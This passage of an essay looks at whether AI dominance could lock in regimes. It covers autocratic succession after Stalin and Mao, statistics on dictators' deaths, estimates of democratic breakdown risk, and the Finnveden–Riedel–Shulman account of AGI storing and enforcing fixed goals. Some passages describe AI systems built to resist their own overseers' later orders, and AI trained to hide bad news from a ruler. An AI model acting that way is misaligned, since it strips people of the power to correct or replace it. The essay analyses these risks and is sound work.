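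Shared ownership relies less on the president's good faith. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and their company, Urenco, still operates plants in all three countries. If one government changes its mind, it can't take over the whole business. Allies could own AI data centres jointly in the same way, and put enough of them outside the United States that an American president couldn't switch them all off. But a model's weights are far easier to copy than a uranium plant. The United States could keep a copy, train a better model at home and leave its partners with an old one. Joint ownership would have to cover the chips and the right to future models, and an American government that was already far ahead would have little reason to agree.

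A lasting promise also limits what later voters can change. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that no generation had the right to bind the next, and that every law should expire after 19 years. AI makes his worry more pressing because rules about it become outdated quickly. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a treaty had fixed that number, developers might have found ways to build more dangerous models with less computing, and changing the number would have required the consent of every other country in the treaty. If the diffusion rule had been fixed the same way, people who thought it was a mistake would have needed that consent to change it too.

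Przeworski's account of constitutions suggests which promises are worth making hard to reverse. He argues that rivals can't write a contract covering everything that might happen, so they agree on some limits and let elections decide who controls the rest. A rule that no president may command an automated army alone would make office less valuable and harder to keep by force, so the losing side would find it easier to leave. Export thresholds for chips have neither effect, and a government that gets them wrong should be able to change them.

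## The view that AI could end succession and drift

Autocracies change course even without elections, because rulers die, their heirs disagree, and later generations hold the founders' beliefs less strongly. Some researchers think AI could stop these changes, in democracies as well as autocracies, and so bring about lock-in.

People define lock-in differently. *What is lock-in?* quotes a loose definition, under which something is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. It also gives a stricter one from the physicist Jess Riedel, which requires a "singleton" (Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top) whose values never change. A dynasty likely to rule for a thousand years might be locked in under the loose definition, but not under Riedel's if each emperor could choose new aims.

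### Why past regimes changed from within

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the best-known essay on this subject, "The Totalitarian Threat", for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long, and asks whether that was inherent in them or just luck. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, although the same parties stayed in power.

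Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his heirs announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a closed session of a party congress. Khrushchev had helped carry out Stalin's purges, so the regime could change direction under someone who had served it for decades. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, was 22 when Stalin died, and Stalin's police had arrested both his grandfathers. He relaxed censorship, allowed contested elections and gave up Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

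In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan argues that the Soviet Union collapsed because Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He thinks Stalin would have murdered a few million people and stayed in charge. This explanation leaves out a failing economy and a dozen republics that wanted more independence or to leave altogether. But by August 1991, when hardliners attempted a coup, loss of belief in the Soviet system had reached the troops who would have had to do the shooting. They never stormed the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

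In China the change came faster. Mao died on 9 September 1976, and less than a month later his chosen heir, Hua Guofeng, had Mao's widow and her three closest allies arrested. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, had more power than Hua. Deng then broke up the collective farms and invited in foreign investors.

Mao and Stalin could have tried harder to choose successors who agreed with them, but naming an heir is dangerous. The political scientist John Herz called this the "crown prince problem" in 1952. Officials court the heir, who can reward them for longer than the ruler can, and the heir has a reason to want the ruler gone. Without an heir, the ruler is safer but a succession fight is more likely. The economist Gordon Tullock, who studied dictatorship in *Autocracy* (1987), thought this was one reason so many autocracies become hereditary. A son is usually young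 enough to wait, and officials who fear a fight can agree on him without agreeing on much else.

Tullock's work also suggests why heirs believe less. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan argues, in what he takes to be Tullock's spirit, that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers. A party that has been in power for forty years instead attracts people who join because it offers a good career.

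In his book on the successions after Stalin and Mao, and in the podcast *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023), the historian Joseph Torigian argues that personal prestige, compromising information and the support of soldiers and police explain the rise of Khrushchev and Deng better than the usual account, that their colleagues preferred reform. In June 1957, most of the Soviet leadership's inner committee wanted to remove Khrushchev. The defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, flew members of the larger Central Committee to Moscow on military aircraft, and they kept Khrushchev in office. An army that followed only a dead ruler's instructions would leave much less room for this kind of politics.

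Caplan also argues that a totalitarian state competing with freer and richer ones has to let some of its future leaders study them, or it will fall behind. Those leaders then learn how badly their own system works. He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the main political danger is movement towards world government.

### Most regimes outlive their rulers

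The evidence indicates that a dictator's death is not usually a turning point, although Stalin's and Mao's were. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examines all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Their summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, compares those deaths with other ways autocrats left power, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

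| Outcome | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime in place a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime in place five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |
| If the regime fell, another autocracy followed | 70% | 54% |

By these figures, roughly ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year, and only about three of those countries became democracies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz reason that a ruler who dies in office leaves behind officials who chose to support the regime and want to keep their privileges. These officials can usually agree on a successor. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after 25 years of rule, power should have gone to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite settled on the prime minister and little else happened.

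Comparing death in office with other exits makes death look a bit less disruptive than it is, because coups and revolts are often attempts to end the regime, and rulers who die in office are the ones who kept control until the end. A count of natural deaths also leaves out succession fights that start before the ruler dies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz thought in 2016 that Zimbabwe would be at higher risk of instability if Robert Mugabe died in office, but the army removed him in November 2017 after he dismissed the vice-president who expected to succeed him.

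Highly personalised dictatorships, which had no strong party or military behind them, collapsed in 22% of cases when the leader died, compared with 6% for more institutionalised ones. Rulers who died in office had served 16 years on average, so a regime whose rulers all died in office after that long would go through about six deaths in a century. If the risk stayed the same each time, an institutionalised regime would have a 69% chance (0.94⁶) of surviving all six, and a personalised one a 23% chance (0.78⁶). One ruler's death is therefore a poor reason to expect change, but repeated deaths still make it hard for a regime to last for centuries.

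These figures also measure only whether a regime survived, while Caplan was mostly interested in what it did afterwards. The Soviet regime would count as a clear survival because it outlived Stalin by 38 years, but the Soviet Union was much less frightening in 1960 than in 1950. If AI ended succession, losing the drift that follows a ruler's death would matter at least as much as preventing the occasional collapse.

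### How AI could keep a regime's goals fixed

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most careful account of how this could happen in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can, would let an institution pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years. They describe what the technology would make possible and don't predict that anyone will do it.

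The institution would start by storing its goals without loss. A written constitution preserves words, but the people who understood what the words meant die. A digital record could also preserve AI systems trained to share the founders' values or perhaps, one day, working emulations of the founders' brains. Regular error correction could keep digital copies from decaying. Suppose a file has three copies, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. If a computer compares the copies every year and restores whatever two of them agree on, a given bit goes wrong only when at least two copies flip it in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion, and more copies would make it smaller.

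Stored goals do nothing by themselves, so AI systems would also have to interpret and enforce them. They could do the work of judges, officials and soldiers, and consult the stored goals in situations the founders hadn't foreseen. AI systems wouldn't retire or have children who study abroad, but they might drift as they learned, just as people do. To prevent this, the institution could restart them from the original version, test them before giving them any authority and have several copies check each other's decisions.

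The same systems would protect the institution from internal revolt, however much its citizens or even its leaders came to hate its goals. Soviet soldiers in 1991 could decide that the regime wasn't worth killing for, but machines restarted from an old copy would be no more likely to refuse after a hundred years than on their first day.

Backups in many places could protect the institution's stored goals from earthquakes and fires, but a stronger foreign state could still find and destroy them. The institution therefore must have no outside rival capable of defeating it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that this would be possible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself.

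AI dominance would achieve this step without anybody's agreement. It would also weaken the pressure that Caplan describes, because a state with no serious rivals could safely keep its future leaders away from foreign ideas, even if it became less inventive as a result. But dominance alone would not be enough. The dominant state would have to keep other countries from catching up, possibly for centuries. It would also have neighbours whose citizens might live better than its own, unless it ruled them too or blocked news about them. And a military lead would not make a government store its goals or hand its courts to machines.

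According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan puts the chance of a perpetual totalitarian regime at 5% over the next thousand years. The charity thinks the chance is much lower, mainly because most regimes that lasted a long time still wouldn't last forever. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century could shape the whole future, says in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his case, and that his main treatment of it is "pretty hand-wavy". For somebody living in the dominant state, though, a regime that couldn't change for 200 years would be nearly as bad as one that couldn't change for a million, and it would need much less than perfect storage.

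### China without an heir

Deng had seen what happened when a leader stayed until death, and China's 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms. The presidency is mostly ceremonial, and the more important jobs of general secretary and military chairman had no term limit. Still, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao both eventually handed over all three posts. In March 2018, the legislature voted 2,958 to two to remove the presidential limit.

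Xi Jinping now appears likely to stay in power after the next party congress, due in the autumn of 2027, when he will be 74. 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) describes him preparing for a fourth term with no heir and a leadership reduced by his own purges. A full fourth term would keep him in charge until 2032, twenty years after he took power.

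On 24 November 2026 the Party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, counts Chen as the fourth member of the current Politburo to fall, after He Weidong, Ma Xingrui and Zhang Youxia. The Politburo had 24 members when it took office in 2022. Xi held Chen's Shanghai post for part of 2007, before becoming Party leader. Observers had seen Chen as a possible choice for the Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026).

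The official charge is suspected severe violations of discipline and law. Bishop admits to not knowing why Chen is in trouble, so it would be rash to assume that Xi was removing a rival. However, Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, reads the case as an example of Herz's problem, in which a ruler has to arrange the succession but can't tolerate a successor. The investigation leaves one fewer plausible candidate to succeed Xi, whatever the reason for it.

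Judging by past autocracies, the Party would probably keep power if Xi died next year without an heir. It has around 100 million members and has survived worse crises. But Xi has made the regime more personal than it was under Hu, so its risk of collapse may be higher than the 6% rate for institutionalised dictatorships. It is much harder to guess what his successors would do with the Party's power. ZN.ua's *Із дипломами Гарварду, але вірні партії*, relaying a report by The Economist, says that the next generation of officials could make up more than 40% of the new Politburo. These officials differ from Xi's contemporaries in education and experience, but they won't necessarily pursue different policies.

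A dominant AI could help Xi, or whoever follows him, in at least three ways. First, it could guard the ruler so well that he could safely name an heir, because generals would no longer command anyone and the heir would gain nothing by winning them over. Second, it could make it easier to choose an heir who sincerely agreed with the ruler. 80,000 Hours points out that better lie detection would help a regime avoid promoting anyone who isn't a true believer. Third, it could carry out the ruler's instructions after he died, leaving the heir little to decide.

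Safe heirs would make the Party more stable but wouldn't prevent drift, because an heir who passed every test at 50 might think differently at 70. Only AI that kept enforcing a dead leader's instructions would prevent drift. A ruler might prefer to avoid succession by extending his own life. In September 2025 a microphone in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the prospect of people living to 150. Caplan also lists longer lives for dictators among the changes that would make totalitarianism last.

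### Would AI make closed systems more stable?

Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argues more broadly in a Nepali Times essay that technology can change how a country's stability relates to its openness. Two decades ago he plotted stability against openness as a "J-curve", in which closed autocracies are fairly stable, mature democracies are more stable, and countries in between are the least stable. He thinks the early internet favoured open countries because it helped citizens to organise, while large datasets, surveillance and algorithms that influence behaviour favour whoever controls them.

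Bremmer expects AI to make the most closed and the most open countries more fragile at first. Later, as the technology improves and fewer people control the best models, he thinks it could strengthen autocracies and weaken democracies until closed systems are the more stable ones. The Chinese Communist Party would then have a stronger tool of repression, and a small group of technology executives would gain influence over American public life, making China and the United States look rather similar. He thinks decentralised, open-source AI could prevent this, and points to engineers in Taiwan who are building on a model from China's DeepSeek.

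He may be right about surveillance, but stability in his sense is weaker than lock-in. A stable country can absorb a shock, such as a recession or a disputed succession, and may still change a good deal over fifty years. His argument also leaves mostly open whether autocrats will use AI well. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how they come to make disastrous decisions. Repression makes a dictator's hold on power safer for now but makes the consequences of losing it worse. The dictator therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty than competence, and they make worse decisions or can't stop the dictator from making them. Those decisions create new threats, and the dictator responds with more repression. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

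This is drift within a single reign. A loyal and expert AI adviser might interrupt it, but only by giving the dictator bad news, and a dictator who punishes people for that might well train the AI not to do it. Dominance could also let a badly run regime last. A stronger coalition drove Saddam's army out of Kuwait after seven months, but a dominant autocrat would never face a stronger coalition.

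### Freezing a democracy in 1850

A democracy could use the same methods to protect itself. AI systems might store its present constitution, interpret it faithfully and refuse to help anyone who tried to overthrow it. This would appeal to anyone who expects a coup or slow erosion. Constitutions can drift in bad directions as well as good ones. The Fifteenth Amendment has banned racial barriers to voting since 1870, but by the early twentieth century Southern states were using literacy tests and poll taxes to keep most of their Black citizens from voting, and federal courts and Congress largely let them. A powerful AI that faithfully enforced the amendment would have stopped this.

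If Americans had been able to build such an enforcer in 1850, though, it would have helped keep people enslaved. The country had 23 million people, of whom 3.2 million were slaves. The Constitution required free states to give up people who escaped from slavery, and a new Fugitive Slave Act required federal officials to catch them and ordinary citizens to help. People often refused. In February 1851 a crowd of mostly Black Bostonians burst into a courtroom, freed a man named Shadrach Minkins and helped him on his way to Canada. Prosecutors failed to convict anyone for it. Machines enforcing the law would have found Minkins sooner and guarded the door. Law-following AI wouldn't have helped him either, because the order to seize him was lawful.

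The designers might have tried to avoid this by freezing only the procedures and letting later generations change everything else. That would have been better, but the procedures protected slavery. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, and in 1850 there were 15 slave states and 16 free ones. If every slave state had refused, abolishing slavery by amendment would have required a country of 60 states, ten more than it has today. The states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865, after a civil war that killed at least 600,000 people and left new governments in the defeated states. An AI system built to uphold the procedures of 1850 might have prevented the war, and slavery could have lasted for generations.

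Women and most free Black men also couldn't vote, so the power to correct the country's mistakes lay mainly with people who didn't suffer from them. And some politicians wanted to lock slavery in. In early 1861 both houses of Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant.

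Americans in 2026 presumably have blind spots too, which by definition they can't list. There is also no clean line between rules that keep a democracy open to correction and rules that settle what it does. Rules about who may vote do both. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that segregated schools violated a constitutional guarantee of equal protection adopted in 1868, by a generation that mostly tolerated such schools. The wording hadn't changed, and the country was much better off because the judges didn't consider only what that generation would have expected.

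### How change could still get in

Disagreement about what a founder meant is one reason to doubt that any state could freeze its goals completely. After Mao died, Hua Guofeng's supporters declared that China should uphold all of Mao's decisions and follow all of his instructions. Deng's supporters answered with "seek truth from facts", itself one of Mao's slogans. Both sides had access to everything Mao had published but disagreed about which part of it mattered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could reply that a good enough model of Mao would settle the question. It might, but people give different answers depending on how a question is worded and what they have just been told, so whoever briefed the model would have a good deal of influence over the result.

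People with access to the system could also split into factions. If one person can change the stored goals, the state depends on that person's views and health, as autocracies always have. If any three of five keyholders can change them, the keyholders will bargain over the third vote. Fear could divide them even if they shared the same goals. In 1953 Stalin's heirs worried that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security police, would use it against them. They had army officers arrest him that June, and he was shot in December. An official who maintained the AI systems would frighten colleagues at least as much. The designers could remove the keys, but then nobody could correct a mistake.

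The argument requires AI that has exactly the intended goals. Current methods can't guarantee this, so there would probably be mistakes. Spare copies protect against random damage, which is unlikely to strike two copies in the same place, but not against a misunderstanding in the original. If the original misread the founders, every copy would share the error and find the others' work correct. The regime might then break down when its machines did something disastrous, or it might be locked into goals that nobody had chosen, which is arguably worse than being locked into Mao's goals.

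Finally, rulers change their minds. Chiang Ching-kuo ran Taiwan's secret police for his father, Chiang Kai-shek, before he took over the government. As president he tolerated the founding of an illegal opposition party in 1986 and ended 38 years of martial law in 1987. If he had been able to lock in his views of 1955, Taiwan might still be a dictatorship. An autocrat who wanted to prevent such a change would have to build machines that disobeyed his own later orders, and few people who have fought their way to absolute power would want that. He would be more tempted to keep control for life and have the machines' goals freeze at his death. But then his heirs would have years to look for a way around the instruction, and he would have to trust whoever maintained the machines to leave it alone.

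## Do rich, long-established democracies break down?

People who expect American constitutional government to survive AI dominance can point out that no democracy as rich or as old as the United States has ever broken down. Those who expect rapid capture or slow erosion mostly accept this, but they think the record comes from governments that needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and that a state with dominant AI might need far fewer of them. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the past rate of breakdown still applies, and that rate is itself less certain than it looks.

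### Wealth, age and survival

The best-known evidence on wealth and democratic breakdown comes from Adam Przeworski, Michael Alvarez, José Antonio Cheibub and Fernando Limongi, who studied countries around the world from 1950 to 1990. They counted a country as a democracy if voters chose its government in elections that the opposition had a real chance of winning, and they recorded a breakdown in any year when that stopped. A democracy with an income below $1,000 per person had an expected lifespan of about eight years, compared with about a century for one with $4,000 to $6,000. The richest democracy to break down was Argentina, where the army took power in 1976, when income per person was $6,055 in 1985 prices. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that income without a breakdown.

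Treisman's *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) updated this kind of analysis. A 2021 draft of the article, *Is democracy in danger?*, lists the richest democracies to fail. By two of its measures, the richest was Hungary in 2018, with an income of about $26,000 per person. That is about double the previous record, Argentina's, which would be roughly $13,000 in the same prices. American income in 2018 was about $55,000, still more than twice Hungary's.

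Milan Svolik studied the age of democracies more than their wealth. A democracy that has lasted thirty years may be safe or may only have been lucky, and nobody can observe the difference directly. Svolik's 2008 model therefore assumes that some democracies are consolidated and face almost no risk, while others could fail in any year. According to Treisman, Svolik's later work shows that the odds of survival improve dramatically after about 20 years. In that work, published in 2015, Svolik found that democracies become safer from military coups as they age, but found no similar improvement for takeovers by elected leaders who abolish or manipulate elections.

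This weakens the case for relying on the age of American democracy, since an executive coup and a slow erosion of elections would both start with people already in office. Coups have also become rarer, and incumbents caused 76% of the breakdowns since 1972 in one of Treisman's data sets. His models suggest that long experience of democracy helps against both dangers, but the results are often not statistically significant.

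### Treisman's estimates for the United States

Treisman used survival models, which estimate how the yearly chance of breakdown varies with a country's characteristics. These include income, economic growth, years of democracy, earlier breakdowns and the politics of neighbouring countries. A breakdown happens when a country falls below the line that an index draws for democracies, so the answer depends on the index:

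- The Polity project scores countries from −10 to 10, and Treisman counts 6 or more as democratic. The American risk was 0.04% a year.
- V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, has a category for countries that are at least electoral democracies. The American risk of dropping out of it was 0.07% a year.
- Freedom House, an American organisation, rates countries as free, partly free or not free. The risk that the United States would stop being "free" was 0.6% a year.

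By the Polity measure, no democracy has failed when its risk of breakdown was as low as that of the United States in 2018. Germany's risk in 1932 was 115 times as high. The US economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise the country's risk to the level Chile faced in 1972, the year before its coup.

Two years after that estimate, Polity's coders decided the United States was no longer a democracy. Treisman thinks they broke their own rules, and most political scientists would probably agree that American democracy didn't end in 2020. But either the coders made a serious mistake about one of the world's best-documented countries, or something happened that the model had given a one-in-2,500 chance.

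How long a country has been a democracy also depends on the measure used. By Polity's count, the United States had been a democracy for 218 years in 2018, including the decades when it had slavery. V-Dem starts the count in 1921, after women won the vote, and had classified the country as a *liberal* democracy, with strong courts and civil liberties, for only about 50 years. Portugal lost its liberal democracy status after 44 years.

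The models leave out some of the threats that worry the pessimists. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* names four: polarisation, conflict over who belongs to the nation, high inequality and the growth of executive power. Treisman found no reliable measure of polarisation covering enough countries and years, so the models don't include it. They do include inequality, which had no significant link to breakdown.

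### How few cases there are

A record without failures can't prove that the risk is tiny. If rich democracies had faced a risk of 0.4% a year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no breakdown in 736 years. Any estimate far below 0.4% must therefore rely partly on extending a trend observed in poorer or younger democracies.

Even 736 exaggerates the evidence, because Denmark in 1972 was much the same country as in 1971, and a recession or war can endanger many democracies at once. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a post on a personal blog, tries to correct for this. It starts from 1,076 years of democracy, estimates how many of them are independent, and arrives at a risk of 0.2% to 1%, about 10,000 times the figure it takes from Przeworski. The post acknowledges that choosing a figure within that range is a judgement call, but its general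 point is right.

### What a yearly risk means over 50 years

If the risk of breakdown is h every year, the chance of lasting 50 years is (1 − h)⁵⁰.

| Yearly risk | Where the figure comes from | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Treisman, using Polity | 98% |
| 0.07% | Treisman, using V-Dem | 97% |
| 0.1% | Illustration | 95% |
| 0.5% | Illustration | 78% |
| 0.6% | Treisman, using Freedom House | 74% |
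| 1% | Top of the Skeptonomics range | 61% |
| 2% | Illustration | 36% |

Two people could both call the yearly risk of breakdown "very low", one meaning 0.1% and the other 1%, and still disagree a lot about how likely their grandchildren are to live in a democracy.

The risk of breakdown shouldn't be assumed constant, since it varied widely even before AI. In Treisman's summary of the research for Good Authority, the American risk reaches almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century and falls below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. AI could make it jump again. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year for 40 years but 3% a year during the ten years in which AI takes over most military and government work. The chance of democracy lasting all 50 years is then 0.999⁴⁰ × 0.97¹⁰, or about 71%, and nearly all of the danger falls in that decade. The risk could also drop afterwards if the country came through with good safeguards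 and no serious foreign enemy.

It may be unclear how AI will change a democracy's annual risk of breakdown. If 0.1% and 2% seem equally likely, the democracy's chance of lasting 50 years is the average of 95% and 36%, or about 66%.

The formula also treats every breakdown as permanent, but Greece returned to democracy after seven years of military rule, and Chile after less than seventeen. If AI let a regime do without the people who usually abandon it, a breakdown could last much longer, so the same yearly risk would be more serious than before.

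### The United States in 2025 and 2026

V-Dem's annual *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for more than 50 years. It remains an electoral democracy, so this isn't a breakdown by the broader V-Dem measure that Treisman used. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, the country fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in one year.

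Most of the decline was in checks on the president. V-Dem's score for Congress's ability to restrain the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, the lowest in over a century, while the courts' score fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. President Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, and Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. The election measures did not lower the index, but V-Dem rescores most of them only in election years, so the 2025 figures still described the 2024 vote.

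Losing the "liberal" label doesn't always lead to further decline. In V-Dem's data at the time, Chile and Czechia lost it in 2019 or 2020, but by 2025 they ranked 16th and 11th in the world. The American decline is much larger, though. Nord and colleagues calculate that Viktor Orbán needed about four years to do comparable damage in Hungary, and Narendra Modi about a decade in India.

*U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares the first seven months of Trump's second term with backsliding in Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Türkiye. It found that the United States was moving unusually fast, but that the damage so far was less severe than in most of the others. Trump had put more effort than his counterparts into controlling the executive branch, for example by dismissing 17 inspectors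 general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside agencies. He had attacked judges and ignored some of their orders, but he hadn't rewritten the constitution or made the deep institutional changes seen elsewhere. A later president could reverse much of this fairly easily. But control of the executive branch would be very useful to a president who wanted the White House alone to control AI systems.

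Political scientists have become a little more positive since then. Bright Line Watch, a group of academics that has surveyed experts since 2017, asks them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026. That is the highest of Trump's second term but below every rating recorded under Biden. Of the 568 experts, 55% said the country had free and fair elections with only moderate checks on power, and 41% said it had unfair elections with weak checks.

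The experts also gave an average 8% probability that by 2032 those in power would face no real checks and Americans would be unable to vote them out. Spread evenly over six years, that is about 1.4% a year, some 35 times Treisman's Polity estimate. In May 2017 a similar group put the chance of breakdown within four years at 11%, according to The Monkey Cage's *A new expert survey finds warning signs* (2017). Most people would say no breakdown followed, which is weak evidence against the forecast, since something with an 11% chance usually doesn't happen. But Bright Line Watch has compared many past forecasts with events and found its experts tend to be too pessimistic.

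The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 came after the July survey. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 in the House, according to a report the next morning (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted a normal midterm, and told John Sides in an interview that she was "too cautious" (*What the midterm showed about American democracy*, 2026). Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and the president's party lost despite redrawn districts. *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America’s Democracy* (Okafor, 2026) argues that American democracy is still "in the red" despite the result.

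The result is good evidence that Americans could still vote a governing party out of Congress, but much weaker evidence about whether elections decide policy. The better test starts in January, when a Congress that opposes the president can use the investigative and spending powers that its predecessor hardly used.

### Can experts measure democracy?

All of these indices except the election results depend on somebody's judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that experts might have become gloomier without democracy getting much worse. They looked at things anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. In a comment on their work, Treisman added that global democracy remains close to its all-time high even on measures that rely on judgement.

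Researchers from V-Dem replied that countable facts miss a lot of backsliding. A government can hold elections on time, and even lose some, while it frightens journalists and packs the courts. An autocrat who knows which facts outsiders count can also keep those facts looking normal. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the experts apply the same standard every year.

A fall in experts' ratings of a democracy may not mean that it has weakened. American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, while Bright Line Watch was running a survey in December 2025 and January 2026. *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) found that ratings of American democracy fell afterwards. Experts might have marked the country down because they disliked its foreign policy, or because they reasoned that a president who attacks another country without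 a vote in Congress faces weaker checks than they had thought. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

V-Dem's leaders disagree about how to present its data. In a commentary for the 2026 report, four of the five principal investigators criticise the report's "inflated language" and call the lines between its categories arbitrary. They point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in liberal democracy in 2025. But they stand by the data and call the fall in American liberal democracy the "big story" of the year and the largest annual decline in the country's history.

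Gloom among experts is therefore a much more plausible explanation for falling scores in the world as a whole than in the United States. A slow change in mood could explain a world average that slips by a few thousandths, but it could hardly explain a drop of 0.18 in one country in one year. Countable events also suggest that American democracy has declined. Bright Line Watch tracks 37 specific threats to it with the forecasting site Metaculus, and 11 of them had happened by August 2026. Experts might still exaggerate the size of the decline, but the exact score matters less than its direction.

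### A record from before AI

None of the breakdowns in these data happened in a state that dominated AI or could replace most of its soldiers and officials. This matters most for the variables that seem to protect democracy. In Treisman's Polity model, a country with ten times the income faces about a quarter of the risk, other things being equal. Faster growth and a more capable state are also associated with lower risk. AI dominance would probably bring all three, so the model would predict almost no risk of democratic breakdown in a dominant United States.

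That prediction could be right if wealth protects democracy by making people content. But Treisman also cites the theory that development protects it because educated, skilled people are harder to control and better able to resist a power grab. If AI produced the wealth and watched the people, national income could rise tenfold while that protection disappeared. Rich countries have so far had both the wealth and the skilled workers, so the data can't show which of them did the protecting. (Oil states separate the two to some extent, but few of them were democracies to begin with.)

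The historical rates are still a useful starting point because they show how much AI would have to raise the risk. American democracy would be more likely than not to break down within 50 years if the risk averaged about 1.4% a year. That is 34 times Treisman's estimate using Polity, but little more than twice his estimate using Freedom House. Germany's risk in 1932 was 115 times the American risk in 2018, so a risk that high has occurred before, but in a young democracy with a ruined economy. No past case can settle whether AI dominance would be as dangerous for an old, rich democracy, so anyone who expects that has to argue from how the technology would change people's power over their government.

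## Does dominance abroad weaken institutions at home?

The survival figures cover rich democracies in general, most of which never dominated anyone. A few states have been much stronger than their rivals, at least for a while, and their domestic history is more relevant. Two theories give reasons to worry about such a state but differ on the cause. In one, a great military power gets used to secrecy and emergencies, and its executive gains power at the expense of everyone else. In the other, foreign enemies make rulers bargain with the people who have to do the fighting, so a state without serious enemies has less reason to share power.

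### Permanent emergency

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell imagined a country run by soldiers, whom he called "specialists on violence". Bombers had put civilians in as much danger as troops, so he expected the whole country to become a single military enterprise, with officers who had learned to manage factories and public opinion. Plebiscites, in which people could only show unanimous support, would replace elections. The rulers would use war scares to make people accept fewer consumer goods. Scares stop working if nothing ever happens, so the rulers would sometimes want a real war. Lasswell considered this outcome probable but not inevitable.

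His garrison state depends on danger, and a dominant state would face less of it. But its leaders could still exploit scares, and they would have one real fear, that another country might catch up.

The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in Kennedy's White House, worried more about presidents than soldiers. He published *The Imperial Presidency* in 1973 and restated its argument in *The Imperial Temptation*, which appeared in The New Republic about 13 years after Nixon's fall. Congress and the courts trust their own judgement on domestic matters, he argues, but defer to the president on foreign affairs because they lack confidence in what they know. This deference used to be temporary. Congress reasserted itself after the Civil War and again after the First World War, and in the 1930s it passed neutrality laws that Franklin Roosevelt couldn't stop. After Pearl Harbor the sense of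 crisis persisted, so presidents kept their wartime powers, and Nixon used them against political opponents at home.

Schlesinger blames a "messianic" foreign policy that tries to save the world, not military strength itself, for weakening institutions at home. He thinks a policy limited to vital interests is compatible with the separation of powers. On this account, the harm to a dominant state's institutions would depend a lot on what it tried to do with its dominance. An ambitious goal like preventing every other country from building advanced AI would probably require constant surveillance and quick, secret decisions.

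### Rulers who need soldiers

John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth, also political scientists, argue in *Forged Through Fire* that democracy arose from the need for soldiers. The law professor Rosa Brooks summarises the logic in her review, *Democracy Is Dependent on War*. Rich and powerful people don't like sharing power, and they do it when a foreign threat makes poor people valuable to them. Athens needed tens of thousands of ordinary men to row its warships, and it gave them a vote. Medieval lords fought with small forces of heavy cavalry and conceded very little. Gunpowder brought back large armies, but for a time many European kings could pay for them with plunder from the New World. Only the enormous wars of the twentieth century, which needed both money and men, made elites accept universal suffrage. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave all men the vote in 1918.

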